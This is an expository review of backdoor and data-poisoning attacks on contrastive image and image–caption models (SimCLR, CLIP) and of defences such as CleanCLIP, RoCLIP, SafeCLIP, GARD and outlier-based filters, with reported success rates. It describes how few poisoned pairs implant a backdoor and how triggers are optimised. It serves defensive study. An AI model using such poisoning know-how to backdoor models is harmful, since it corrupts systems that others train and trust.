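Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, examined a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Marked images were indistinguishable from others of their true class in the raw pixels, but in the network's last layer before classification, their representations had moved towards the average of the target class.

The NT-Xent loss contains no labels, so relabelling the 2,500 images has no effect on SimCLR's encoder. The square can still help the encoder match positive pairs, with a density ratio of at most 20 because 5% of the images have it. But it appears on dogs, ships and frogs alike, so learning it does not bring a marked dog closer to the trucks. If the augmentations often remove or distort the square, learning it does little to reduce the loss, and a marked dog should end up among the other dogs.

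The classifier is then trained on the embeddings and their labels. If the embeddings encode the square trigger, the classifier can still learn to associate it with trucks, so the defence requires an encoder that is trained without labels and also discards the trigger.

### Training in three stages

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a defence in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They first trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. After supervised training, the marked images formed a cluster of their own. After SimCLR training on the same images without labels, the marked images lay near images of their true class.

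The defence assumes the attacker can alter the training data but not the training procedure. The defender does not need a set of images known to be clean. Training has three stages.

In the first, the defender removes all the labels and trains the encoder with SimCLR.

In the second stage, the defender freezes the encoder and trains a classifier on its embeddings, using all the original labels, including the poisoned ones. The embedding of a marked dog labelled "truck" lies among those of thousands of dogs labelled "dog", so its label is hard to fit and its loss stays high. The defender treats the half of the images with the lowest loss as credible. This half should contain as little poison as possible, but it can leave out some clean images.

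Huang and colleagues measure the loss in this stage with symmetric cross-entropy. It adds a multiple of C(1 − p) to the ordinary loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the image's given label and C is a constant. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ordinary loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the added term hardly changes because it is already near its maximum. In their tests, the added term widened the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images.

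In the third stage, the defender keeps the labels of the credible half, removes the other labels, and fine-tunes the whole network by semi-supervised learning. Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled images together, using the network's own predictions in place of the missing labels.

Huang and colleagues tested the defence with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Three of the four attacks used wrong labels on 5% of the training images. The fourth, a clean-label attack, marked 25% of the images in the target class but kept their correct labels.

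| Data set and trigger | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% | 0.96% | 94.92% | 92.41% |
| CIFAR-10, faint overlay | 98.25% | 1.73% | 94.14% | 92.18% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 98.64% | 0.39% | 94.29% | 91.20% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 99.19% | 0.34% | 94.82% | 91.45% |
| ImageNet subset, patch | 90.49% | 0.26% | 80.23% | 80.99% |
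| ImageNet subset, faint overlay | 95.57% | 0.16% | 82.07% | 81.63% |
| ImageNet subset, warping | 96.22% | 0.33% | 80.98% | 82.05% |

They report a drop in clean accuracy of under two points for the wrong-label attacks, but on CIFAR-10 the drop was between 2.0 and 3.1 points. For a version of the clean-label attack with smaller changes to the images, the drop was 5.2 points.

To test what each stage contributes, Huang and colleagues replaced the contrastive encoder with a supervised one and kept everything else, and the patch attack succeeded 100% of the time. With the contrastive encoder and a classifier trained on all the labels, the attack succeeded about 5% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 82%. Adding the last stage raised clean accuracy by ten points and lowered attack success to 1%.

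They also tested an attacker who knew the network's design and optimised the trigger so that images containing it would cluster even after contrastive training. This attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.02% of the time with it. However, the attacker had optimised the trigger against one trained encoder, and the defender's encoder started from different random weights.

### What later tests found

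The decoupling defence was a standard point of comparison for several years. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) retested it against six attacks, five of which poisoned 10% of the images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, attack success ranged from 15% to 100%. The six results average 69%, although the average given in the paper is 73%. On Tiny ImageNet with a larger ResNet, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

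The failure lies mainly in the second stage. The next table gives the percentage of poisoned images in the supposedly credible half, for the five attacks with a 10% poisoning rate. Choosing half the data at random would give 10%, and the worst possible choice would give 20%.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: poison in credible half | CIFAR-10: success | Tiny ImageNet: poison in credible half | Tiny ImageNet: success |
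|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.9% | 14.7% | 19.9% | 100% |
| Warping | 2.8% | 15.3% | 19.2% | 100% |
| Optimised patch | 8.9% | 100% | 19.6% | 100% |
| Different for each image | 11.6% | 83.2% | 19.9% | 100% |
| Faint overlay | 11.6% | 99.9% | 19.9% | 100% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the filter kept almost all the poison. For the patch, about 9,955 of the 10,000 poisoned images were in the credible half. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to hard-to-learn clean images, whose losses overlap with those of the poisoned ones. But overlap alone would leave only about 10% of the credible half poisoned, so the poisoned labels must have been easier to fit than most of the clean ones.

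Class imbalance may be part of the reason. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 0.5% of the images, but after the attack about 10% of all images have the target label. A weak classifier that favours the most common label will give those images a low loss even if it can't detect the trigger. Imbalance can't explain the result for the clean-label attack, which adds no images to the target class. The filter flagged only 1% of the marked images in that attack. The embeddings may have retained the trigger, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that SimCLR's encoder output keeps much of the information that the projection head discards.

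Zhao and Wressnegger also tried using only the C(1 − p) term to separate the images. Attack success fell from 83% to 53% for the trigger that differs for each image, but only from 99.9% to 96.8% for the faint overlay, so the defence was still inadequate.

The two papers' results differ sharply even on similar attacks. Huang and colleagues reported that their defence still worked with 20% of the data poisoned, so the higher poisoning rate alone should not have made it fail. Zhao and Wressnegger used the defence's default settings, but were comparing it with their own method. Neither paper identifies the cause of the difference.

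Their method, HARVEY, does not use contrastive training. It relies on the observation that poisoned images often reach a low loss early. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes this observation as a central inspiration for defences during training. HARVEY trains a reference model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible. In each of 20 rounds, the model trains on the images with the lowest loss and unlearns the images that look clean. The images that this model fits best are probably poisoned, so the defender removes them and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, average attack success was 0.85%, and clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of undefended training.

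HARVEY is also much faster than the decoupling defence. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 0.52 hours, HARVEY 0.95 and the decoupling defence 19.25, the longest because its contrastive training needs many more passes over the data.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses the same observation differently. Its method adds a side branch to the network, steers suspicious images into the branch during training, and then removes the branch along with the backdoor it has learned. The paper reports better results than ten earlier defences against ten attacks. Both methods depend on a trigger being easier to learn than the content of an image, which is usually true under supervised training.

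### When the images are the poison

The clean-label attack uses correct labels, so checking which labels are credible can't reveal the poison. The trigger appears only on images of one class, and a contrastive encoder can learn that association from the images themselves.

The overlap calculation of Cheng and colleagues shows how. In this example, there are four equally common photographs, two of trucks and two of dogs. An unmarked truck photograph always gives a view of a truck, and an unmarked dog photograph always gives a view of fur. A marked photograph gives a view of the mark alone 30% of the time and its usual view otherwise. The table gives c₁ − c₂, which is positive if training pulls two views together and negative if it pushes them apart.

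| Photographs with the mark | Mark and truck | Mark and fur |
|---|---|---|
| One truck and one dog | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| One truck only | +0.021 | −0.038 |

If the mark appears equally on trucks and dogs, as in a wrong-label attack, training links it equally to both. If it appears only on trucks, training pulls the mark towards trucks and away from dogs, even without labels. When a marked dog appears later, the part of its embedding that comes from the mark points towards the trucks. A mark that survives augmentation in both views also gives the model a shortcut for matching them.

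Huang and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests because, they wrote, these attacks require control over training, but *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) had already shown that altered images were enough for some of them. With 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned, a classifier built on a MoCo v2 encoder wrongly assigned 1,683 marked test images to the target class. The effect was much weaker with 0.05% poisoned. Distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean data, reduced the wrong assignments to 38. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) reported at least 99% attack success on CIFAR-10 with at most 1% of the data poisoned.

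The contrastive loss also hinders the attacker. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that alignment ties the trigger to the target class, but uniformity pushes different photographs carrying the trigger apart, which weakens that link. Triggers borrowed from attacks on supervised training often failed for this reason. When Sun and colleagues adapted the trigger to contrastive training, their attack on SimCLR with ImageNet-100 succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 6% and 47% for two earlier attacks. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of an unpoisoned encoder's, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

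The semi-supervised stage of the decoupling defence is open to a similar attack, since it also learns from unlabelled images. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) showed that an attacker can backdoor semi-supervised learning through its unlabelled data. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) found that letting a network label its own data does not by itself remove a backdoor.

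### Normal and backdoor learning intertwined

Defences against supervised backdoors usually look for differences between poisoned and clean images. Li, Pang and colleagues found in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023, published 2024) that contrastive training removes most of these differences. They attacked supervised and contrastive training with the same kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

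Under supervised training, the loss on poisoned images dropped much faster than the loss on clean ones, while under contrastive training the two fell at about the same rate. The marked images formed a separate cluster from the clean images of the target class in the supervised networks' embeddings, but the two groups overlapped heavily in the contrastive networks' embeddings.

Li and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training has to learn from a poisoned image. A supervised network needs to learn only the trigger, because the label links it to the target class. A contrastive encoder needs to learn both the trigger, which links the marked images to one another, and the normal content, which links them to the target class. Making the trigger stronger tests this explanation. As the trigger got stronger, attack success under supervised training climbed to about 100% and stayed there,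 while under contrastive training it rose and then collapsed. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, success was 9.8% for a one-pixel patch, 57.0% for a patch five pixels wide and 0.1% for one ten pixels wide. A large patch presumably hides or outweighs the content that the attack depends on.

Most of the existing defences tested failed because of the overlap. One flags the images that reach a low loss early. When it flagged 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training. Random flagging would catch 1%. Another defence removes the neurons that clean images leave inactive. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the supervised backdoor, but in the contrastive encoder, removing neurons lowered clean accuracy along with attack success.

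Li and colleagues also examined the decoupling defence, focusing on its confidence filter because a victim of a contrastive attack would carry out the first two stages anyway. The classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean images of the target class, and its confidence varied less on the poisoned ones, so no threshold separated the two groups well. They concluded from these scores that the defence tends to be ineffective against contrastive attacks, but did not report attack success after the third stage.

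HARVEY and the side-branch method probably have the same limitation, because both rely on poison being easy to learn. They were designed for supervised training, where the evidence supports that assumption.

### Finding the poisoned images

Li and colleagues noticed that, after contrastive training, marked images still lie much closer to one another than clean images of any single class do. They therefore removed the densest clusters from the training set and trained again. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this filter removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 13.3%, and clean accuracy fell by two points. A stricter definition of a cluster discarded only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, enough for the attack to succeed 43.8% of the time. A slower clustering method removed 99.6% of the poisoned images without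 discarding any clean ones.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) saw the same density in a wider comparison, *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. They tested six published attacks, including the one from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), on SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, and each attack poisoned 1% of the images. The table gives attack success across the four methods. Chance on CIFAR-10 is about 10%.

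| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 patch attack | 13% to 39% | Near chance |
| The 2022 attack | 10% to 98% | Near chance |
| Sun and colleagues' attack | 91% to 93% | About 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | 88% to nearly 100% | About 85% to nearly 100% |
| Two attacks aimed at a known later task | About 10% | Not tested |

The last two attacks were designed for a target class absent from the encoder's training data. In this test, the data contained thousands of clean images of trucks, the target class, and Dai and colleagues think these interfered with the false association. Contrastive training therefore resists some poisoned images, but the two newest attacks remained strong in nearly every case.

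Results for the same attack can also vary widely between laboratories. The 2022 attack, against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 1% poisoning, succeeded 32% of the time in Sun and colleagues' experiments and 98% of the time in Dai and colleagues'. Neither paper traces the gap to a particular setting.

Other defences look for the trigger or repair the encoder. PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), searches unlabelled data for images with a suspicious patch. In one test with BYOL, it found 99.7% of the poisoned images, but only 54.8% of the images it removed were poisoned. *DEFUSE* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and checks each input when the system is in use. It uses a generative model to reconstruct an image from the embedding, then compares the meaning of the reconstruction with that of the input. If an image of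 a dog with the trigger has the embedding of a truck, the reconstruction and the input should differ in meaning.

Distillation worked very well in 2021 but has had less complete success since. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026), Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues attacked methods that cluster images without using labels at any stage. They report that distillation with a small clean data set restored much of the clustering but did not fully remove the trigger's influence.

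### Do augmentation and temperature change the risk?

Huang and colleagues' argument depends on strong augmentation, which they say damages triggers so much that the encoder can't learn them. In experiments, the effect of augmentation depends on the trigger. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* found that, in supervised training, strong augmentation completely defeated one clean-label attack that had poisoned 5% of the data, but two others worked despite it with only 0.2% poisoned. Granziol found that random crops and flips helped only when combined with a penalty on how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the input, and the penalty lowered clean accuracy.

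For encoders trained without labels, *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* tested stronger augmentation during later fine-tuning. This change lowered the average number of marked images that the classifier wrongly put in the target class from 97.6 to 63.1, and reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 points. That encoder had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, so the result may not carry over to SimCLR. Sun and colleagues varied the augmentations in contrastive training itself and found that augmentations can damage a trigger and hinder the attack. These studies do not plot attack success against augmentation strength the way Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against colour distortion.

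Temperature has received less attention. Sun and colleagues varied SimCLR's temperature, among other training settings, to check their own attack, but that test is too narrow to show how vulnerability depends on τ in general. Dai and colleagues' comparison of four contrastive methods can't show it either, because the methods differ in much more than temperature.

Theory does not clearly predict whether a low temperature helps the defence. Marked images become hard negatives for one another once the encoder starts to detect the mark. A low temperature concentrates the repulsion on hard negatives, including these and others from the anchor's own class, so it should help to break up the cluster of marked images. But it also lets the encoder learn stronger associations, including the one between a rare trigger and the target class.

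## Poisoned image–caption pairs and the defences that change the pairs

CLIP learns from images and captions collected from the web, and nobody checks whether each caption fits its image. While SimCLR forms positive pairs by augmentation, CLIP pairs each image with its caption, so anyone who controls a caption in the training data controls a positive pair. A photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball is a false positive pair, and the loss pulls their embeddings together as it would for a true pair.

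Early in training, a false pair may pull harder than a true one, because the pull, (1 − P)/τ, is strongest when the positive's probability P is low. Suppose a batch has 1,024 pairs, τ is 0.07 and all mismatched similarities are 0. A true pair that has reached a similarity of 0.5 has P = 0.55 and a pull of 6.4. A false pair still at 0 has P = 0.001 and a pull of 14.3. The loss does not distinguish a false pair from a true one that the encoders have not yet learned.

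The encoders can lower the loss on a false pair by moving the image's embedding, the caption's embedding or both, but the usual attack works only if the image's embedding moves. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that when one image appears with several captions about the same thing, moving the image's embedding is simpler than moving every caption's.

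### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis were the first to measure how many false pairs an attacker needs. They trained CLIP-style models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million captioned web images. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular image without using a trigger. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, 40% of the models assigned the chosen image to the attacker's class in zero-shot classification over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With 15 poisoned pairs in a different set of 15 million, 20% of the models did.

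A backdoor has to work on any image that contains the trigger, so it needs more pairs. Carlini and Terzis reached 50% attack success by poisoning 0.01% of CC3M, or 300 pairs. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning needed 0.1% of the data just to misclassify chosen images. The poisoned models' zero-shot accuracy was not significantly lower than normal, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the attack. The average similarity between two images was 0.78 when both contained the trigger, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images.

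Curiously, zero-shot classification was sometimes vulnerable when a linear classifier trained on the same encoder was not. Carlini and Terzis left this unexplained.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) later created a backdoor with even fewer poisoned pairs. In *CleanCLIP*, they reached 95% success with 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million. They trained for 64 passes with batches of 128, compared with 30 passes and batches of 1,024 in the 2021 experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

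### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning a poisoned model on pairs known to be clean does almost nothing to remove the backdoor if the loss stays the same. They poisoned 1,500 of CC3M's pairs, trained a model on the result, and fine-tuned it for 10 passes over 100,000 clean pairs. With the ordinary CLIP loss, a visible patch still triggered the backdoor 99.8% of the time. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalise the encoder's response to it.

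CleanCLIP, their defence, adds a contrastive loss within each modality, meaning images with images and text with text:

L = L_CLIP + λ (L_image + L_text)

L_image works like SimCLR's loss, and L_text applies the same kind of loss to captions and lightly edited copies of them. The weight λ is 1 by default. The table gives attack success after each kind of fine-tuning, with average zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in the last row.

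| Trigger | No defence | CLIP loss only | Within-modality losses only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Faint overlay | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Warping | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Patch on images with true captions | 83.6% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 18.9% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 18.5% |

The within-modality losses remove the backdoor, but on their own they damage the match between images and captions that zero-shot classification depends on. The CLIP loss preserves that match. In the poisoned model, the average similarity between an image and its copy with the overlay was 0.19. CleanCLIP raised this to 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a model trained without poisoned data.

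These models are weak because 3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP, so Bansal and colleagues also poisoned the released CLIP model, trained on 400 million pairs, by fine-tuning it on data that included 1,500 false pairs. CleanCLIP, this time with 250,000 clean pairs, cut attack success from 94.6% to 17% and lowered zero-shot accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

The main drawback is the amount of clean data needed. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the visible patch still succeeded 53% of the time. Labelled images allow a stronger defence. When Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, attack success was 0.17% or lower for all four triggers. That defence suits a user with one fixed set of categories, but the resulting model can no longer match images with arbitrary text.

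### Giving images other captions

CleanCLIP repairs a model after it has been poisoned. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, which aims to prevent the damage during pretraining, when no clean subset is available. RoCLIP changes which caption counts as the positive.

RoCLIP keeps a pool of recent caption embeddings, about 2% as large as the data set. In every third pass over the data, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. The other passes use the ordinary CLIP loss. RoCLIP augments both images and captions in every pass.

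This works because thousands of dog photographs with dog captions push the weights in the same direction, so true pairs quickly become similar. A dog photograph with a basketball caption lacks this reinforcement. Early in training, the caption in the pool nearest to that photograph is therefore probably about a dog or something unrelated, and the false association weakens.

On one million pairs from CC3M, RoCLIP cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 93.75% to 12.5% (from 15 of 16 chosen images to 2) and that of a backdoor attack from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot performance on ImageNet dropped from 9.6% to 6.6%, although Yang and colleagues describe RoCLIP's zero-shot performance as similar to CLIP's. Linear evaluation accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1%. Each pass took about 6% longer, mostly because of the augmentation.

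A smaller experiment, on 100,000 pairs, separated the pool from the augmentation.

| Training | Targeted attack | Backdoor | Linear evaluation, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentation alone nearly eliminated the backdoor and produced the best embeddings. The pool helped most clearly against the targeted attack, but it lowered accuracy. For heavier poisoning, Yang and colleagues switched captions in every second pass. Attack success stayed at 12.5% or below even when 1% of the data was poisoned, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for CLIP.

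### Keeping doubtful pairs out of the cross-modal loss

RoCLIP also removes true captions from clean images, which may explain much of its loss of accuracy. The same group's next method, SafeCLIP (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024, *Better Safe than Sorry*), removes captions only from pairs that look suspicious.

Training starts with five passes that contrast images only with images and captions only with captions. A dog photograph with a false basketball caption moves towards other dog photographs, while its caption moves towards other basketball captions. Each positive is a stored nearest neighbour, because pairing two copies of the same image would let triggered images form a tight group of their own.

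SafeCLIP next makes a single pass with the CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This pass links large groups, such as dog images with dog captions, but is too weak to link individual false pairs. SafeCLIP then fits two overlapping bell curves to the image–caption similarities and treats a pair as safe if its probability of belonging to the higher curve is above 0.9. On one million pairs, this selected about 11% of the data and cut the proportion of poisoned pairs from 0.05% to 0.000375%.

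For the rest of training, SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss to safe pairs and only the within-modality losses to all others. After each pass, it ranks all pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

The next table shows the results for CC3M, with attack success in the first five rows and accuracy on ImageNet in the last two.

| | CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
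| Visible patch | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch on images with true captions | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint overlay | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Warping | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 19.4% | 5.8% | 18.2% |
| Linear evaluation | 33.2% | 21.8% | 34.3% |

Both defences stopped the attacks, but only SafeCLIP kept the model useful. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RoCLIP, which trained for 24 passes while the others trained for 48, although Yang and colleagues say longer training makes RoCLIP much easier to poison. A SafeCLIP pass takes about a tenth longer than a CLIP pass because it also updates the safe set.

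The defence is sensitive to the number of slow CLIP passes in the warm-up. In one test, the usual warm-up, which has one slow pass, left 0.09% of the poisoned pairs in the safe set. Omitting that pass raised the share to 12%, and adding a second raised it to 6.8%. The usual settings worked on four data sets, but all of them are far smaller than the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP.

### Does CleanCLIP fail on poisoned data?

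Both pretraining papers argue that CleanCLIP is no substitute for their methods. In the RoCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 100,000 poisoned pairs with CleanCLIP's loss. The backdoor succeeded 49% of the time, the same rate as with the plain CLIP loss, while the targeted attack succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 75% with the plain loss.

The SafeCLIP paper goes further and says that CleanCLIP's loss increases attack success on poisoned data. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the within-modality losses, which gather the triggered images into a group that the CLIP loss can more easily tie to the false captions. The mechanism is plausible, but their evidence is the RoCLIP experiment, in which attack success did not increase for the backdoor and fell substantially for the targeted attack.

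Bansal and colleagues had already run a similar test. When they pretrained on poisoned CC3M data with their combined loss, the patch attack still succeeded 91% of the time, the overlay 99% and the warping about 88%. Only the patch on images with true captions failed, succeeding 0.01% of the time. The loss was therefore a poor defence during pretraining in both tests. CleanCLIP was designed for a defender who has a poisoned model and some clean pairs, and these experiments don't test it in that situation.

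SafeCLIP uses the same within-modality losses as CleanCLIP on poisoned data. Unlike CleanCLIP, it withholds the cross-modal term from doubtful pairs, so the choice of which pairs get that term seems to matter more than the within-modality losses.

### How clean must the clean data be?

Fine-tuning defences have since improved, and one of them, *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), has been tested to find how much poison in the cleaning data is too much. Clean images contain no trigger, so for each one GARD searches for a faint change across the whole image, and separately for a small patch, that moves the embedding as far as possible. It then trains the encoder to give the altered images their original embeddings, while applying the ordinary CLIP loss to the clean pairs. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

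They tested it on versions of the released CLIP model that they had poisoned. The table gives attack success for the vision transformer, one of the two image encoders. BadCLIP and BadVision are newer attacks that optimise the trigger so that images carrying it already resemble the target class. BadCLIP's trigger is a small patch, and BadVision's is a faint change to the whole image.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP, 500,000 pairs | CleanCLIP, 20,000 images | GARD, 20,000 images |
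|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.9% | 31.5% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Faint overlay | 99.9% | 0.1% | 33.4% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP | 99.9% | 77.5% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| BadVision | 99.6% | 18.4% | 80.8% | 0.6% |

CleanCLIP did badly against BadCLIP even with half a million pairs, and with 20,000 images it barely affected either kind of patch. GARD kept attack success below 1% for all six attacks on both encoders, and also for two attacks designed with knowledge of GARD. It took 42.5 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 215 minutes for CleanCLIP on its larger data set.

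GARD also has higher zero-shot accuracy than CleanCLIP, at 58% to 62% against about 55%. But this comparison favours GARD, because it fine-tunes on labelled ImageNet images and the test uses the same 1,000 categories. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on CC3M pairs instead, the model's accuracy at matching images with captions fell by 2 to 8 points.

GARD is very sensitive to poison in the data it uses to clean a model. Wang and colleagues added images with the original trigger and the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean images, then used the mixture to clean a BadCLIP model.

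| Poisoned images added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success after GARD | 0.8% | 19.0% | 68.7% | 83.1% | 98.8% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so it can't be used to detect the backdoor. Two images in 20,000 is 0.01%, the same proportion Carlini and Terzis used to create a new backdoor. Reviving an existing backdoor should be easier than creating one, and an image left over from a different attack would probably do less harm. The concern about poisoned cleaning data is still justified, although the experiments first offered to support it tested something else. Defenders can best address it by checking the images by hand, which is far easier with 20,000 images than with 500,000.

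### Poisoned pairs as outliers

Another approach is to find the false pairs and remove them before training. One way is to compare each image with its caption, but this is unreliable if the model doing the comparison was trained on the same poisoned data. In the RoCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues tested this after one pass of training, with a threshold chosen by looking at the known poisoned pairs. Removing 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 16% of the clean ones, and the targeted attack still succeeded more than half the time. With 20 times as much poison, the same filter would have removed 98% of the clean pairs.

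Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, look at an image's neighbours instead. They train CLIP on the suspect data, embed every image, and compare each with a random sample of the others. Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the sample, with k = 16 for example. One of their scores is

score(q) = average over the k neighbours o of d(q)/d(o)

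An image in an ordinary region has about the same spacing as its neighbours and scores close to 1. If an image's 16th-nearest neighbour is at distance 1.0 and its neighbours' 16th-nearest neighbours are at 0.5, it scores 2. A refined version, DAO, also adjusts for the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that triggered images form unusually dense clusters, because those clusters are far from everything else. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image in a random sample of 1,024 has a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one. Its nearest neighbours are then distant clean images. Even at 1%, the sample would contain only about ten others, fewer than the 16 neighbours used to compute the score.

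Huang and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. For ten attacks on models with a ResNet-50 encoder, DAO's AUC was between 97.1% and 99.96%. The AUC of SafeCLIP's filter was between 46% and 86%, but SafeCLIP needs only a safe set with little poison in it, not a good ranking of all the data. With a vision transformer, DAO's AUC ranged from 71% to 98%, with the lowest for a patch on images with true captions. A defender can avoid this problem by filtering the data with a ResNet and then training any encoder on what is left.

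To test the filter as a defence, they removed the 10% of CC3M with the highest scores and trained again from scratch. Attack success fell below 1% for all but two kinds of trigger, which ended slightly above 1%, and accuracy hardly changed. Their copy of CC3M had 2.3 million pairs, so at 0.01% poisoning the filter removes about 230,000 pairs to catch about 230. Accuracy held up partly because many outliers are junk, such as placeholders for pictures that are no longer available.

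Detection took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older detectors. The defender also has to train a model on the poisoned data first, which took roughly 100 hours on a single card, and then train another on the cleaned data.

The detector also found 798 similar images in CC3M that all have the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, though no attacker is known to have planted them. Huang and colleagues used optimisation to recover a trigger for that caption, and the resulting pattern made the model match 92% of ImageNet test images to it. On a publicly released model trained on a larger data set, a pattern recovered in the same way worked 99% of the time. An optimised pattern can sometimes mislead a clean model too, so these percentages alone don't prove that the repeated images caused the effect. But the images make up 0.03%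 of CC3M, three times the proportion that sufficed for a deliberate backdoor.

### Looking for the captions that poisoned pairs share

The captions of poisoned pairs also resemble one another, because they all name the attacker's target. Chen, Li and colleagues use this similarity in a detector called CASCADE, described in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (August 2026).

CASCADE first uses an image-captioning model to predict a text embedding from each image. It measures how similar the image is to this predicted embedding and to its actual caption, and treats a large gap between the two as suspicious. The 100 pairs with the largest gaps become a reference set, and CASCADE accepts a group with small gaps as clean. For each remaining pair, it computes the average similarity between the pair's caption and the 100 reference captions. If this average is low, CASCADE declares the pair clean.

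A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the cutoff. In theory, it lets the user choose the maximum proportion of poisoned pairs that go undetected. This guarantee assumes that the reference pairs are typical of all the poisoned pairs, which is doubtful because the first stage picks them for being extreme.

Chen and colleagues compared defences against nine attacks, each poisoning 0.5% of the CC3M pairs.

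| Defence | Average attack success | Success of BadCLIP | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 19.7% | 89.6% | 54.3% |
| RoCLIP | 7.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |
| DAO filter | 3.7% | 11.6% | 56.1% |
| InverTune | 0.5% | 0.5% | 55.9% |
| CASCADE | 0.1% | 0.3% | 58.2% |

Accuracy near 59% implies that these models started from the released CLIP, because training from scratch on CC3M gives about 19%. RoCLIP is meant for training from scratch, so this test doesn't match its intended use. InverTune guesses the target class, reconstructs the trigger and then tunes the model to ignore it. It looks nearly as strong as CASCADE, but Wang and colleagues found a weakness three months later. InverTune guesses the target with a small patch, while BadVision's trigger covers the whole image. InverTune picked the wrong class, and the attack still succeeded 55.7% of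 the time.

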